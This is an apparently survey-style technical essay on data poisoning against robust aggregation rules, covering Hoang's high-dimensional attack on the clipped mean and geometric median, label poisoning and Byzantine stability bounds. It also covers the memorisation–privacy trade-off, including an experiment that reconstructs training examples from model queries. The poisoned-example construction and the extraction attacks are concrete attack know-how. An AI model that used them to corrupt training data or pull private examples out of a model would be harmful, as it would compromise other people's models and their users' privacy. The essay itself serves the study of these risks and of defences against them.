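Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming convexity. They instead assume that the gradient is large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Users with poisoned data can then force an excess loss of order (f/N)·G²/μ. Training with momentum and the trimmed mean achieves the same order even against Byzantine users, so the excess loss they can force is larger by at most a constant factor. This is because the proof of the lower bound only requires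 corrupted users to act as honest users with different data would, which poisoners can also do.

The 2024 paper also compares fake accounts with tampering inside honest ones. If attackers can change b of each user's m examples, the additional loss is of order (b/m)·σ²/μ, where σ² is the spread of gradients among one user's examples. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider fake accounts the greater threat, because users' data often differ a lot. By their formula, when the corrupted share is the same in both cases, this is true only if G² is larger than σ². One person's sentences also vary, so which attack is the greater threat for language data is an open empirical question.

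### Where Byzantine users do more harm

These results suggest that a theorem about Byzantine users also applies to poisoned text. However, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) finds that the two differ in their effect on accuracy on new data. The paper measures uniform stability, the most that the loss on any example can change when someone replaces one honest training example. An unstable learner depends heavily on the particular examples it was trained on, so its results on the training data are a poor guide to its results on new data.

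They analyse a robust rule called SMEA, which averages the N − f gradients that agree best with one another, where f of the N users are corrupted. For convex losses, poisoned data add a term proportional to f/(N − f) to the instability. Byzantine users add a term at least on the order of √(f/(N − 2f)) if they make up at least a third of all users. With 5 corrupted users among 15, the expression is 0.5 for poisoned data and 1 for Byzantine users. With 7 among 15, the values are 0.88 and 2.6.

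Byzantine users do more damage because they can react during training. In the worst-case construction, half of the honest users send +c and half send −c. The Byzantine users send a value somewhat above +c, so SMEA groups them with the users sending +c and discards those sending −c. They also watch the messages for a change in a single honest example. If they see one, they start pushing the model in the opposite direction, so that one example determines where training ends up.

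Poisoners must choose their data before training starts, and the loss function limits the gradients their data can produce. They can still cause some instability. Suppose three users have gradients 0, −1 and 0.99, and the rule averages the closest two, which are 0 and 0.99. If a changed example moves the first gradient to −0.01, the closest two become −0.01 and −1, and the average jumps from about +0.5 to about −0.5.

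The results are compatible with the earlier equivalences. The 2022 paper analyses training without a robust averaging rule. The 2024 paper assumes that honest users draw new examples at every step, so the model has no fixed training set to depend on too closely. Boudou and colleagues consider datasets collected in advance, which developers usually train on.

Their separation, however, applies only to one averaging rule on a constructed problem, with at least a third of the users corrupted. In a one-dimensional simulation with 15 users, Byzantine users also did more harm when fewer than a third of the users were corrupted. It is unknown whether the gap below one third is ever more than a constant factor, so the theory does not yet cover one malicious user in a thousand.

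The lower bound on error in estimating an average therefore remains relevant to models trained on web text, because attackers can cause that error with data that look honest. Bounds that assume attackers can watch and react are harder to apply to these models.

### When attackers can change only the labels

Some attackers are weaker still and can change labels but not inputs. For example, a spammer inside an email system may be able to mark spam as "not spam" without controlling which messages are used for training. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study such attackers in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* and find that the undefended mean can outperform the robust rules.

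If a share η of the users is poisoned, the overall mean gradient is 1 − η times the honest mean plus η times the poisoned mean, so it differs from the honest mean by η times the distance between the honest and poisoned means. This error is at most ηA, where A is the greatest distance between a poisoned user's gradient and the honest mean. This bound is no use against Byzantine users, who can make A as large as they like. But for softmax regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability for each class, Peng and colleagues prove that changing labels cannot make A arbitrarily large.

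The error of a robust rule depends instead on ξ, the greatest distance between an honest user's gradient and the honest mean. FABA repeatedly discards the vector farthest from the average, and centred clipping shortens vectors that lie too far from a reference point. When each honest user holds data from only one class, A and ξ are of the same order, and the squared errors compare as follows, in multiples of ξ² and ignoring constant factors.

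| Rule | Order of squared error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | η² | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | η²/(1 − 2η)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | η²/(1 − 3η)² | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Centred clipping | η | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order η² times the smaller of A² and ξ², so no rule can improve on the mean here by more than a constant factor.

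In their experiments, one of ten users relabelled each digit b as 9 − b, or gave each image the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. When each user held images of only one class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. All rules fell short of the accuracy reached without an attack. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the poisoned user held every image of one class and nobody else could supply the right label. When the images were divided among users at random, the plain mean was clearly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression on MNIST.

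The mean has a further advantage when users train without a server and average only with their neighbours. If one of a user's three neighbours is poisoned, 25% of the models that user averages are poisoned, counting the user's own, even if only 10% of the whole network is poisoned. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that robust rules depend on this local share, while a suitably weighted mean depends on the global one. They also stress that label poisoning is far from the worst attack.

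### The poison of dimensionality

Attackers who can choose the inputs as well are much more dangerous. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proves that they can defeat two popular robust rules if the model has enough parameters. This theorem goes further than the one in the survey on impossible safety, which Hoang co-wrote. It applies to actual training problems, linear and logistic regression, and the attackers can aim for any model they choose.

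A linear model predicts the label y as θ·x, where the input x is a vector with d coordinates. An example's gradient is (θ·x − y)x. An attacker can produce any gradient g at a given θ by submitting the input x = g with the label y = θ·g − 1. Without a defence, one poisoned example can therefore cancel the sum of the honest gradients at whatever θ the attacker chooses, making that θ the best fit to the poisoned dataset.

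Hoang considers two defences, the geometric median and the clipped mean, which shortens overlong gradients before averaging. Both limit how far a minority can move a single training step, but Hoang shows that this does not protect the trained model.

The reason is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. A random unit vector in d dimensions typically has a component of around 1/√d along any fixed direction, or 0.001 for a million parameters. Each honest gradient points along its own input x or directly away from it. If the inputs point in random directions, a gradient clipped to length 1 contributes only about 1/√d towards the right answer, and the rest is in irrelevant directions. Poisoners can make all their gradients point the same way, so each contributes its full length of 1. P poisoned examples can therefore offset H honest ones once P reaches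 about H/√d, or equivalently once d reaches about H²/P².

The theorem makes this precise. For any target θ, with probability at least 1 − 2/d over the honest data, there are P poisoned examples that make the target a stationary point, under these conditions:

- the distribution of honest inputs is isotropic, meaning that it looks the same in every direction;
- d ≥ 1,024;
- H ≥ 6,272 · d · ln d;
- d ≥ 169 · H²/P².

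Training stops if it reaches a stationary point, because the robust rule returns zero there. Hoang proves that the average honest gradient, after clipping to length 1, has length at most 12/√d. Allowing for chance variation raises this bound to 13/√d, and the number 169 is 13². The bound holds however honest users label their examples, because a label affects only the gradient's length and whether it points along x or in the opposite direction.

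### What the constants imply

If 1% of the data are poisoned, H/P is about 100 and the last condition gives d ≥ 1.69 million. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure when trained on web data. But for d = 1.69 million, the third condition requires about 1.5 × 10¹¹ honest examples, or 90,000 per parameter, along with 1.5 × 10⁹ poisoned ones. Hoang's alternative for smaller datasets requires P ≥ 728 · √(H ln d), which still means about 7.6 × 10¹⁰ honest examples when H/P = 100.

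Such huge numbers reflect a cautious proof more than a limit on the attack. In linear regression without label noise, the average honest contribution can be calculated directly, and it is about 0.8/√d instead of 12/√d. The irrelevant parts of the H gradients do not cancel completely, and together they have a length of about √H. For the geometric median, the poisoners then need roughly

P² ≥ 0.64 · H²/d + H.

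With a million honest examples and 10,000 poisoned ones, about 6,400 parameters are enough. If d is extremely large, the first term vanishes and P only has to exceed √H, or 1,000 poisoned examples for a million honest ones.

More seriously, the theorem does not show that training reaches the stationary point. This matters most for the geometric median. The easiest attack on it uses inputs that look just like honest ones, labelled as the target model would label them. At the target, these examples have zero gradient and the geometric median is zero, but training may never get near the target. With the clipped mean, training is less likely to miss the target. For linear regression, clipping the gradients amounts to minimising a convex loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Every stationary point of a convex loss is a minimum, so training with small steps will approach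 the target unless there are other minima.

The assumption that inputs are isotropic is stronger. Real inputs such as images vary far more in some directions than in others, so honest gradients may be more aligned with each other than random vectors are. Hoang expects manipulation to require a larger d when the gradients are not isotropic.

Hoang extends the intuition to neural networks, but without a proof. For a classifier, the threshold might be the number of classes times H²/P², up to constants and logarithms. For a model that combines gradients user by user, H and P count users, and the threshold might be H²/P² times the number of examples per honest user. The threshold rises because each honest user's gradient would draw on many examples and carry more information.

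### Smaller models under attack

If high dimension helps attackers, smaller models should be safer. Hoang first tested this on artificial data with 5,000 honest examples. The inputs had 5,000 coordinates for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression, with the most informative ones first, and each model used only the first d. As d increased, the error under attack first fell and then rose, eventually above that of an untrained model. The best d was smaller when there were more poisoned examples. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples out of 5,002 did severe damage. H²/P² was over six million there, far above any d in the experiment, so models well below the theorem's threshold are not necessarily safe.

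The second test used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Hoang replaced the 784 pixels of each image with a chosen number of random features, each a simple function of a random weighted sum of pixels, and trained a linear classifier on them, with ten parameters per feature. More features allow a more accurate classifier but also give attackers more directions in which to shift it. With at most 1% of the data poisoned, the loss on validation images again fell and then rose as the number of features grew, and the largest models did very badly.

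These experiments support the trade-off but do not test the theorem directly. They used the trimmed mean and, on the artificial data, the coordinate-wise median, neither of which the theorem covers. The attackers also sent gradients instead of examples. In linear regression, an attacker can always find an example that produces the desired gradient. But the image tests used random features that lie between 0 and 1, so no image can produce an arbitrarily large gradient. The image results therefore describe Byzantine attackers and may overstate what an attacker who can only upload images could do.

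### Robust rules that compare directions

The clipped mean and the geometric median limit the influence of each gradient separately. Other methods use the covariance of the gradients, which measures how much they vary in each direction. A small group of poisoned gradients can move the average a long way only if they lie far out in a common direction. This increases the variance in that direction, so an algorithm can search for directions with high variance and remove the gradients responsible.

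SMEA, the rule that Boudou and colleagues analyse, works on this principle. For every group of N − f vectors, it computes the variance in the direction where the group varies most, then averages the group for which this variance is smallest. The squared error is at most κ times the largest variance of the honest vectors in any one direction, where κ is of order f/N if the corrupted share is well below one half. Searching through all groups is impractical, since there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to leave out 10 users from 100. *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) notes that robust statistics is more than 60 years old, but that the first efficient algorithms with near-optimal error for many high-dimensional problems are recent, citing work from 2016 and 2017.

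The largest variance in any one direction can be far smaller than the spread G², which is the sum of the variances in all d directions. Suppose the coordinates of honest vectors vary independently, each with variance 1, and one user in a thousand is corrupted. With a trillion coordinates, G² is 10¹², and a bound on the squared error based on G² is of order 10⁹. If there are many more users than coordinates, the largest variance is about 1, and a bound based on it is of order 0.001. With a billion users and a trillion coordinates, chance alignments between users' vectors raise the largest variance to about 1,000 and the bound to order 1, which is still a billion times lower than the bound based on G².

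This does not contradict the lower bound on averaging. In the two-scenario proof, honest users differ only along the vector u, so the largest variance and G² are equal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues obtain a squared error of a million by assuming that users may differ by √d or more along one such line. The danger to a real model depends on how users' differences are spread across directions, as well as on their size. A covariance-based rule can do much better if a distance of √d comes from many small, unrelated differences, but it may not if the distance comes from a few strong divisions, such as political ones that affect a large part of the model at once.

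Covariance-based methods also improve robust regression. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) considers Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, which satisfy Hoang's isotropy condition. It gives an efficient algorithm that estimates the parameters with error of order η · log(1/η) · s, where η is the corrupted share of the examples and s is the standard deviation of the label noise. This error does not depend on the number of parameters d, which affects only the number of examples required (about d/η², up to logarithmic factors).

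Hoang's theorem applies to the same problem even without label noise. In that case s is zero, and the 2018 algorithm guarantees zero error. For 1.69 million parameters and 1% poisoned data, the algorithm requires about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is fewer than the 1.5 × 10¹¹ that Hoang's theorem assumes. So linear regression can be protected in this setting, and the failure comes from using the clipped mean or the geometric median.

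Let v be the difference between the current θ and the true parameters. With these inputs and no noise, the gradient from an uncorrupted example is (v·x)x. Its average is v, but its typical length is about √d · ‖v‖, so a rule that uses only lengths cannot distinguish the useful part from the rest. But the variance in any one direction is at most 2‖v‖². With 1% of the examples corrupted, a covariance-based rule therefore has an error of order √(0.01 · 2) · ‖v‖, or about 0.14‖v‖. Unless the constant factor is large, a descent step along the combined gradient still moves θ towards the true parameters, and the error shrinks with v as training proceeds.

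*Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) improved on this by filtering out suspicious inputs and then fitting the rest with Huber regression, which limits the influence of large label errors. The method is near-optimal even when attackers corrupt both inputs and labels, but it requires an upper limit on the corrupted share. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) reduces the error to order η · s in almost linear time when attackers can add bad examples but cannot remove good ones.

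Most of these guarantees depend on knowing how honest inputs vary. An algorithm that does not know their covariance has more trouble distinguishing a direction in which honest data vary a lot from one that poisoners have stretched. The 2018 paper proves that efficient algorithms in a broad class then have an error of at least order √η · s, unless they use resources that grow roughly as d². For 1% corruption, this is 0.1s instead of about 0.05s, again ignoring constants. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), the best possible trade-off between examples, robustness and error is still unknown in this case, even for Gaussian inputs.

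Language data are much less orderly than Gaussian inputs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that the lengths of language-model gradients follow a power law, so a few are far longer than the rest. The variance of honest gradients may therefore be very large, and a guarantee that scales with it would be weak.

The number of parameters also affects how much data is needed. If a model with a trillion parameters (d) required d/η² examples, as linear regression does, protecting it against a corrupted share (η) of one in a thousand would take about 10¹⁸ examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' estimate implies that this is a thousand times the number of words a billion people type in a decade.

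## When accurate learning requires memorisation

Robust averaging rules reduce the influence of training examples that differ sharply from the rest, and differential privacy limits the influence of every example. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume in their second premise that highly accurate models memorise part of their training data, because some of what is worth learning appears in only a few people's data. If all of it appeared in many people's data, neither restriction would reduce accuracy much.

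Modern classifiers of images and text often get 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones, so they must have fitted many labels that the rest of the data did not predict. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that for some kinds of data, avoiding this makes a model less accurate, although older theory treats it as a fault that a good training method should avoid.

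### Label memorisation

Feldman measures how strongly a training algorithm memorises the label of a single example. Let S be the training data, and let example i consist of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. Then

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i],

where h is the trained model. The probabilities reflect random choices during training, such as the initial parameter values.

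In a made-up example, a network correctly labels an unusual photograph of a bobsled in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of runs that leave it out. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.85. A typical photograph might score 0.01, because the other photographs are enough to predict its label. A wrongly labelled photograph can also score close to 1, because nothing else in the data would lead the network to the wrong label.

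The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. A network that gets every training image right but only 76% of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

### Rare groups and outliers

In Feldman's model, data come from many groups, or subpopulations, such as photographs of a particular bird species in flight. All members of a group have the same label, and a learner cannot reliably predict that label without a training example from the group. The group frequencies have a long tail, meaning that rare groups together make up a large part of the data. The learner may have a list of the frequencies, but it has no advance information about which group has which frequency.

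The difficulty comes from singletons, training examples that are the only ones from their group. Suppose a learner receives 1,000 examples. Half of the data come from 500 uncommon groups, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 extremely rare groups, each with a frequency of one in a million. The sample will contain about 184 singletons from the uncommon groups and 500 from the extremely rare ones.

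Learning the label of an uncommon group can improve accuracy on new data by up to 0.1 percentage points. For an extremely rare group the gain is at most 0.0001 points, so its singleton is effectively a useless outlier. But the learner cannot tell from the sample which kind of group a singleton comes from. If there are two equally likely labels and the learner guesses on all 684 singletons, it loses about 9 points of accuracy, nearly all on the 184 useful ones. If it could identify the outliers, it could skip them and lose at most 0.05 points. Because it can't, it has to memorise all 684 singletons to be sure of learning the 184 useful ones.

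The theorem expresses this as a lower bound on error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong).

The cost of each unfitted singleton is

τ₁ = E[q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹],

where n is the number of training examples and q is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The expression q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a group with frequency q appears exactly once in the sample. So τ₁ is the average frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once. In the example, 27% of singletons come from groups with a frequency of 0.001 and the rest hardly matter, so τ₁ is about 0.00027.

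The proof relies on labels and frequencies being independent. The labels in the sample then give no information about frequencies, so the expected frequency of every singleton's group is τ₁. Each singleton that the model gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to the expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for groups that appear two or more times, and the best learner fits every example.

Failing to memorise adds substantial error only if a large part of the data comes from groups with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman shows that τ₁ is negligible when every group is either far more common or far rarer than that, even if the sample contains many singletons. The more common groups almost never appear just once, and memorising the rarer ones barely improves accuracy.

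### A worked example with Zipf's law

Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in text, the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. Feldman considers 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples. The most common group makes up about 9% of the data, and the rarest has a frequency of about one in 570,000.

About 17% of the sample, or 8,500 examples, are singletons, and the group each one comes from is expected to make up a fraction τ₁ of new data, about 0.47/n. Together, these groups will supply about 8% of new data (0.17 × 0.47). With ten equally common labels, a guess is right 10% of the time, so a learner that only guesses on these groups loses about 7 points of accuracy. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, mostly from unavoidable mistakes on groups absent from the sample, and guessing on singletons raises it to about 22%. With two equally common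 labels, the loss is about 4 points.

Memorising singletons can be the best strategy even when some labels are wrong. Suppose that noise replaces a label with a random one with probability 1 − κ. A singleton's observed label is still the most likely to be correct, and the error added by not fitting it falls only from τ₁ to κτ₁. When a mislabelled example belongs to a group with many other examples, the learner can infer the correct label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

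Real inputs such as photographs rarely repeat exactly, so fitting a training photograph helps a model only if it also changes the model's answers on similar photographs. Feldman extends the theorem to learners for which this happens, though the error added by each unfitted singleton is smaller if the connection between similar inputs is weak. The connection exists for nearest-neighbour methods when groups form well-separated clusters, and for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions. It is plausible for neural networks but has not been proved.

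The assumption that useful singletons are indistinguishable from outliers is more debatable. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise existing theory for grouping valid rare examples with noise. They want models to memorise the valid examples and suppress the noise, and object that privacy methods tend to suppress both. In Feldman's model no learner can separate the two. Real examples contain some clues, since a garbled page looks different from a well-written page about a rare disease. A learner that used such clues could memorise less than the theorem suggests, but it would gain little protection against an attacker whose poisoned pages are well written.

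### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image collections. Measuring memorisation directly would require retraining a network many times for every example, or millions of times for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each on a random 70% of the training images. Every image was missing from roughly 600 networks, so they could estimate its memorisation score by comparing these networks with the rest. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes.

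About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on the test images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and wrongly labelled pictures. However, the difference was modest, and accuracy fell surprisingly little in either case.

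The theory also predicts that, because memorising a singleton should help with the rest of its group, there should be pairs of images in which memorising the training image greatly improves accuracy on the test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in the training set raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

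| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. MNIST has few such pairs of training and test images because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

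On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also removed all the training images in these pairs. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The drop on the 888 affected test images, from 72% to 45%, accounts for nearly all of this loss. So memorising these training images helped almost exclusively with a few test images that resembled them.

Some of this benefit comes from the way people assembled the datasets. When a training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in different photographs.

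Another experiment suggests that memorisation is spread through a network. When Feldman and Zhang retrained the whole network on different subsets of CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had scores of at least 0.25. Only 38 did when they trained one network on all the images and then retrained just its last layer on subsets. The earlier layers had already placed memorised images close to others of the same class, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

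These results support the theory for image classification, but they do not prove that memorisation was necessary. A different training method might reach the same accuracy while memorising less. Feldman does cite one experiment on private training, which prevents strong memorisation when ε is small. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

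### Memorising whole examples

A model can memorise that a photograph is labelled "bobsled" without storing the photograph itself. Language models sometimes repeat long passages of their training text, including phone numbers and addresses. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some learning problems, a highly accurate model must retain even details that are useless for the task.

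They measure memorisation with the conditional mutual information I(X; M | P), where X is the training sample, M is the trained model and P is the distribution the sample came from. This is how many bits of uncertainty about the sample the model removes for an observer who already knows P completely. General facts about the data do not count, because the observer already knows them. Later work calls the quantity excess data memorisation.

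Brown and colleagues prove their bounds for two artificial tasks in which each example is a string of up to d bits. Here d is the length of an example, not the number of parameters. A sample of n examples contains on the order of nd bits, and they show that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must retain on the order of nd bits of information about the sample.

### Predicting the next symbol

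One task is a simplified version of language modelling. Each group has a random reference string of d bits. A training example gives the name of a group, the beginning of its reference string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Random errors may flip some of the bits. The trained model receives the beginning of a string from one of the groups and must predict the next bit.

Without errors, and with one training string from the group, the best learner is wrong about 25% of the time. The new string is longer than the training string in about half of all cases, and the learner then has to guess. If a learner's error exceeds this minimum by α, its model must contain at least

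(d + 1)/2 · (1 − h(2α))

bits of information about the training string, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The average length of a training string, including the label, is (d + 1)/2. A learner with 26% error must therefore retain about 86% of the string, and one with 30% error about 53%. At 50% error, which anyone can achieve by guessing, the bound is zero.

The proof treats learning as a game between Alice and Bob. Alice has the training string and sends Bob a message, which corresponds to the model. Bob then receives a new string that ends at a random point and has to name the next bit. Alice does not know where Bob's string will end, so she does not know which of her bits he will need. If he nearly always succeeds when her string is long enough, then her message and the bits before any given position leave little uncertainty about the bit at that position. Adding up these uncertainties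 shows that little uncertainty remains about the whole string, so the message must contain nearly all of it.

So far, the model has retained useful information, because the training string is part of the reference string. When bits are flipped at random, a learner with only one string from a group cannot identify the wrong bits, so it has to retain the errors too. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common groups and 1,000 training strings, with d = 1,000 and a tenth of all bits flipped. About 368 strings will be the only one from their group. By Brown and colleagues' formula, a learner with the lowest achievable error must hold at least 76,000 bits of information specific to its sample.

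### Labelling clusters

In the other task, each group of strings has a small random set of fixed positions, where all its members have the same bits. The remaining bits are drawn at random for each string. The model has to predict which group a new string belongs to.

Suppose d = 1,000 and about 170 positions are fixed. Two strings from the same group agree in about 585 positions, compared with about 500 for unrelated strings. A learner with only one example from a group cannot determine which 170 positions are fixed. Its best strategy is to store every training string and find the one closest to the new string, so it also stores about 830 irrelevant bits per example.

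The proof that a learner cannot do much better uses a strong data processing inequality. By the ordinary data processing inequality, a model that depends on a new example only through the training data cannot contain more information about that example than about the training data. When the new example is only weakly related to the training data, the strong version lowers this limit to a fraction c of the model's information about the training data. The model must therefore contain at least 1/c bits about the training data for each bit about the new example.

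For cluster labelling, c is r², where r is the share of fixed positions. Identifying the right one of k groups takes about log₂ k bits. Brown and colleagues set r² close to 2 ln(k)/d, which is just large enough to allow reasonably accurate answers. Dividing log₂ k by r² gives about 0.72d bits for each singleton, minus an allowance for errors. They conjecture that the true requirement is close to d bits.

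A model needs to memorise much less when each group has more examples. With about log d examples, a learner can identify the fixed positions, because all the examples agree there. The model then needs to store only a few of these positions per group. So a learner with little data may need a far larger model than one with plenty, even if both are equally accurate.

### Reconstructing the training data

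A model can contain information that nobody can extract, so Brown and colleagues attacked a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, both trained on the cluster task. The task had 500 groups, 500 training examples, d = 1,000 and about 170 fixed positions per group. The attacker was given the name of a group with only one training example and tried to reconstruct that example. The attacker could submit any string and see the probability that the model assigned to each group.

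One attack starts with a random string and sets each position in turn to whichever bit gives the target group the higher probability. It recovered every bit from the logistic regression and 94% of the bits from the neural network. Another attack tests each position on many random strings and takes a majority vote. It recovered 97.7% of the bits from the neural network but only 67% from the logistic regression, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

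The neural network retained information about singletons before that information helped it classify new examples. After roughly 750 of 2,000 training steps, it still misclassified nearly all new examples from the singleton groups, but the attack already recovered almost 90% of the singletons' bits, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

The models were small, the data was artificial, and the attacker saw exact probabilities. The experiment shows that ordinary training can store whole examples in a form that simple attacks can extract, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with text.

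### How memorisation falls with more data

The 2021 bounds count only groups with a single training example, and they apply to strings of bits, whereas neural networks represent data as real numbers. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) remove both restrictions in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. They study a learner that receives n examples from one group and must distinguish new members of the group from unrelated data.

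In the main example, unrelated data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the group is a Gaussian cluster around some other point. Two members of the group are only weakly correlated in each coordinate, with a correlation of order 1/√d, but the d coordinates together allow accurate classification from one example. The fraction c in the strong data processing inequality is the square of this correlation, or about 1/d. A useful bit about a new example therefore requires on the order of d bits about the training example.

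With n examples, the sample as a whole is more closely related to a new member of the group, and c rises to about n/d. Any accurate learner then needs excess memorisation of order d/n.

A simple method comes close to this bound by averaging the n examples and keeping only roughly the first d/n coordinates of the average. Averaging reduces the noise, so fewer coordinates are enough. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors when n is at most about √d. If d is 10,000, this covers up to about 100 examples, and the necessary memorisation falls from on the order of 10,000 bits with one example to on the order of 100 bits with 100 examples.

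They find nearly the same trade-off for clusters of bit strings in which every position leans slightly towards one value. Excess memorisation can fall almost to zero here once n exceeds about √d · log d, because a majority vote in each position reveals the centre of the cluster. In the earlier task with fixed positions, memorisation falls much faster, in proportion to d/4ⁿ while n is small compared with log d, because each additional example exposes about half of the irrelevant positions that still looked fixed.

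Here n is the number of examples from one group, not the whole dataset. For a mixture of many groups, Feldman and colleagues show that each group adds to the total according to its own number of examples, with the rarest contributing most. Collecting more data therefore reduces memorisation for groups already in the sample but brings in new groups with one example each. In the Zipf example, the same formulas imply that 500,000 training examples would contain about 12,000 singletons, up from 8,500 among 50,000, but guessing on them would lower accuracy by about 3 points instead of 7.

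### Where the bounds may not apply

Feldman and colleagues argue that the cluster problem is part of language modelling. A language model is a kind of classifier because it predicts the next word from many possibilities, and it represents similar contexts as nearby points. Rare contexts form small clusters with few training examples, and the model has to recognise new members of them. This makes the bounds relevant to language, but the clusters may not be Gaussian, and their correlations may not be as weak as in the theorem.

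The tasks also assume that groups are independent, so learning about one does not help with another. Groups in language are more connected, so someone who has read about many tennis players can make good guesses about an unfamiliar one. Brown and colleagues expect weaker bounds to hold without independence, as long as examples mix useful with irrelevant information and the learner cannot separate them, but they have not proved this.

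All the bounds assume that the learner is not given the distribution in advance. If it were, it could ignore the sample and output the best classifier for that distribution, with no excess memorisation. Real developers are between these two cases, because a model already trained on other text starts with some information about the language.

The theorems also differ in how close to the best possible accuracy a learner must be before memorisation is required. In Feldman's theorem, the learner's error above the minimum rises steadily with the number of singletons it fails to fit. In the next-symbol example with 1,000 groups, however, the bound of 76,000 bits falls to zero once the learner's error is only about one percentage point above the minimum. A developer willing to accept slightly lower accuracy might avoid much of the memorisation in that example, though a bound of zero does not prove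 that this is possible.

Mutual information measures how much information a model contains about its training data. An attacker may be unable to extract that information because reconstruction is too slow or the model's interface reveals too little.

### The conflict with privacy

A learner that fits its singletons cannot satisfy differential privacy with a small ε. Suppose two datasets differ only in the label of one singleton, which is "cat" in the first and "dog" in the second. A learner that always fits singletons outputs "cat" for this input with probability 1 when trained on the first dataset and 0 when trained on the second. No finite ε allows this unless δ is 1. If there are only two labels and the learner fits singletons 99% of the time, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. With δ = 0, exp(ε) must then be at least 99, so ε is at least about 4.6.

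More generally, suppose a singleton has K equally likely labels and the rest of the data don't help identify the right one. Feldman proves that a private learner fits the singleton with probability at most exp(ε)/K + δ. When δ = 0, comparing every pair of labels tightens this bound to exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + K − 1). The table applies the tighter bound to the Zipf example with ten labels, and shows the limit for 10,000 labels, such as surnames.

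| ε | Singletons fitted, 10 labels | Accuracy lost in the Zipf example | Singletons fitted, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 11% | at least 7.1 points | at most 0.01% |
| 1 | at most 23% | at least 6.1 points | at most 0.03% |
| 3 | at most 69% | at least 2.5 points | at most 0.2% |
| 5 | at most 94% | at least 0.5 points | at most 1.5% |
| 8 | at most 99.7% | almost none | at most 23% |

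The conflict between accuracy and privacy is serious only for small ε when there are few possible labels, but with many labels it persists at much larger values of ε, where the formal privacy guarantee is already weak. Unlike the error from the noise that privacy adds to averages, this conflict arises only for information that appears once or a few times.

Retaining whole examples conflicts with privacy more severely. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits excess memorisation to about 1.44ε bits per example on average. The best learner in the next-symbol example needs 76 bits per example, so its ε must be at least 53. Brown and colleagues point out that the information such learners must memorise is also the most likely to be sensitive, since it consists of peculiar details of people or cases that appear only once.

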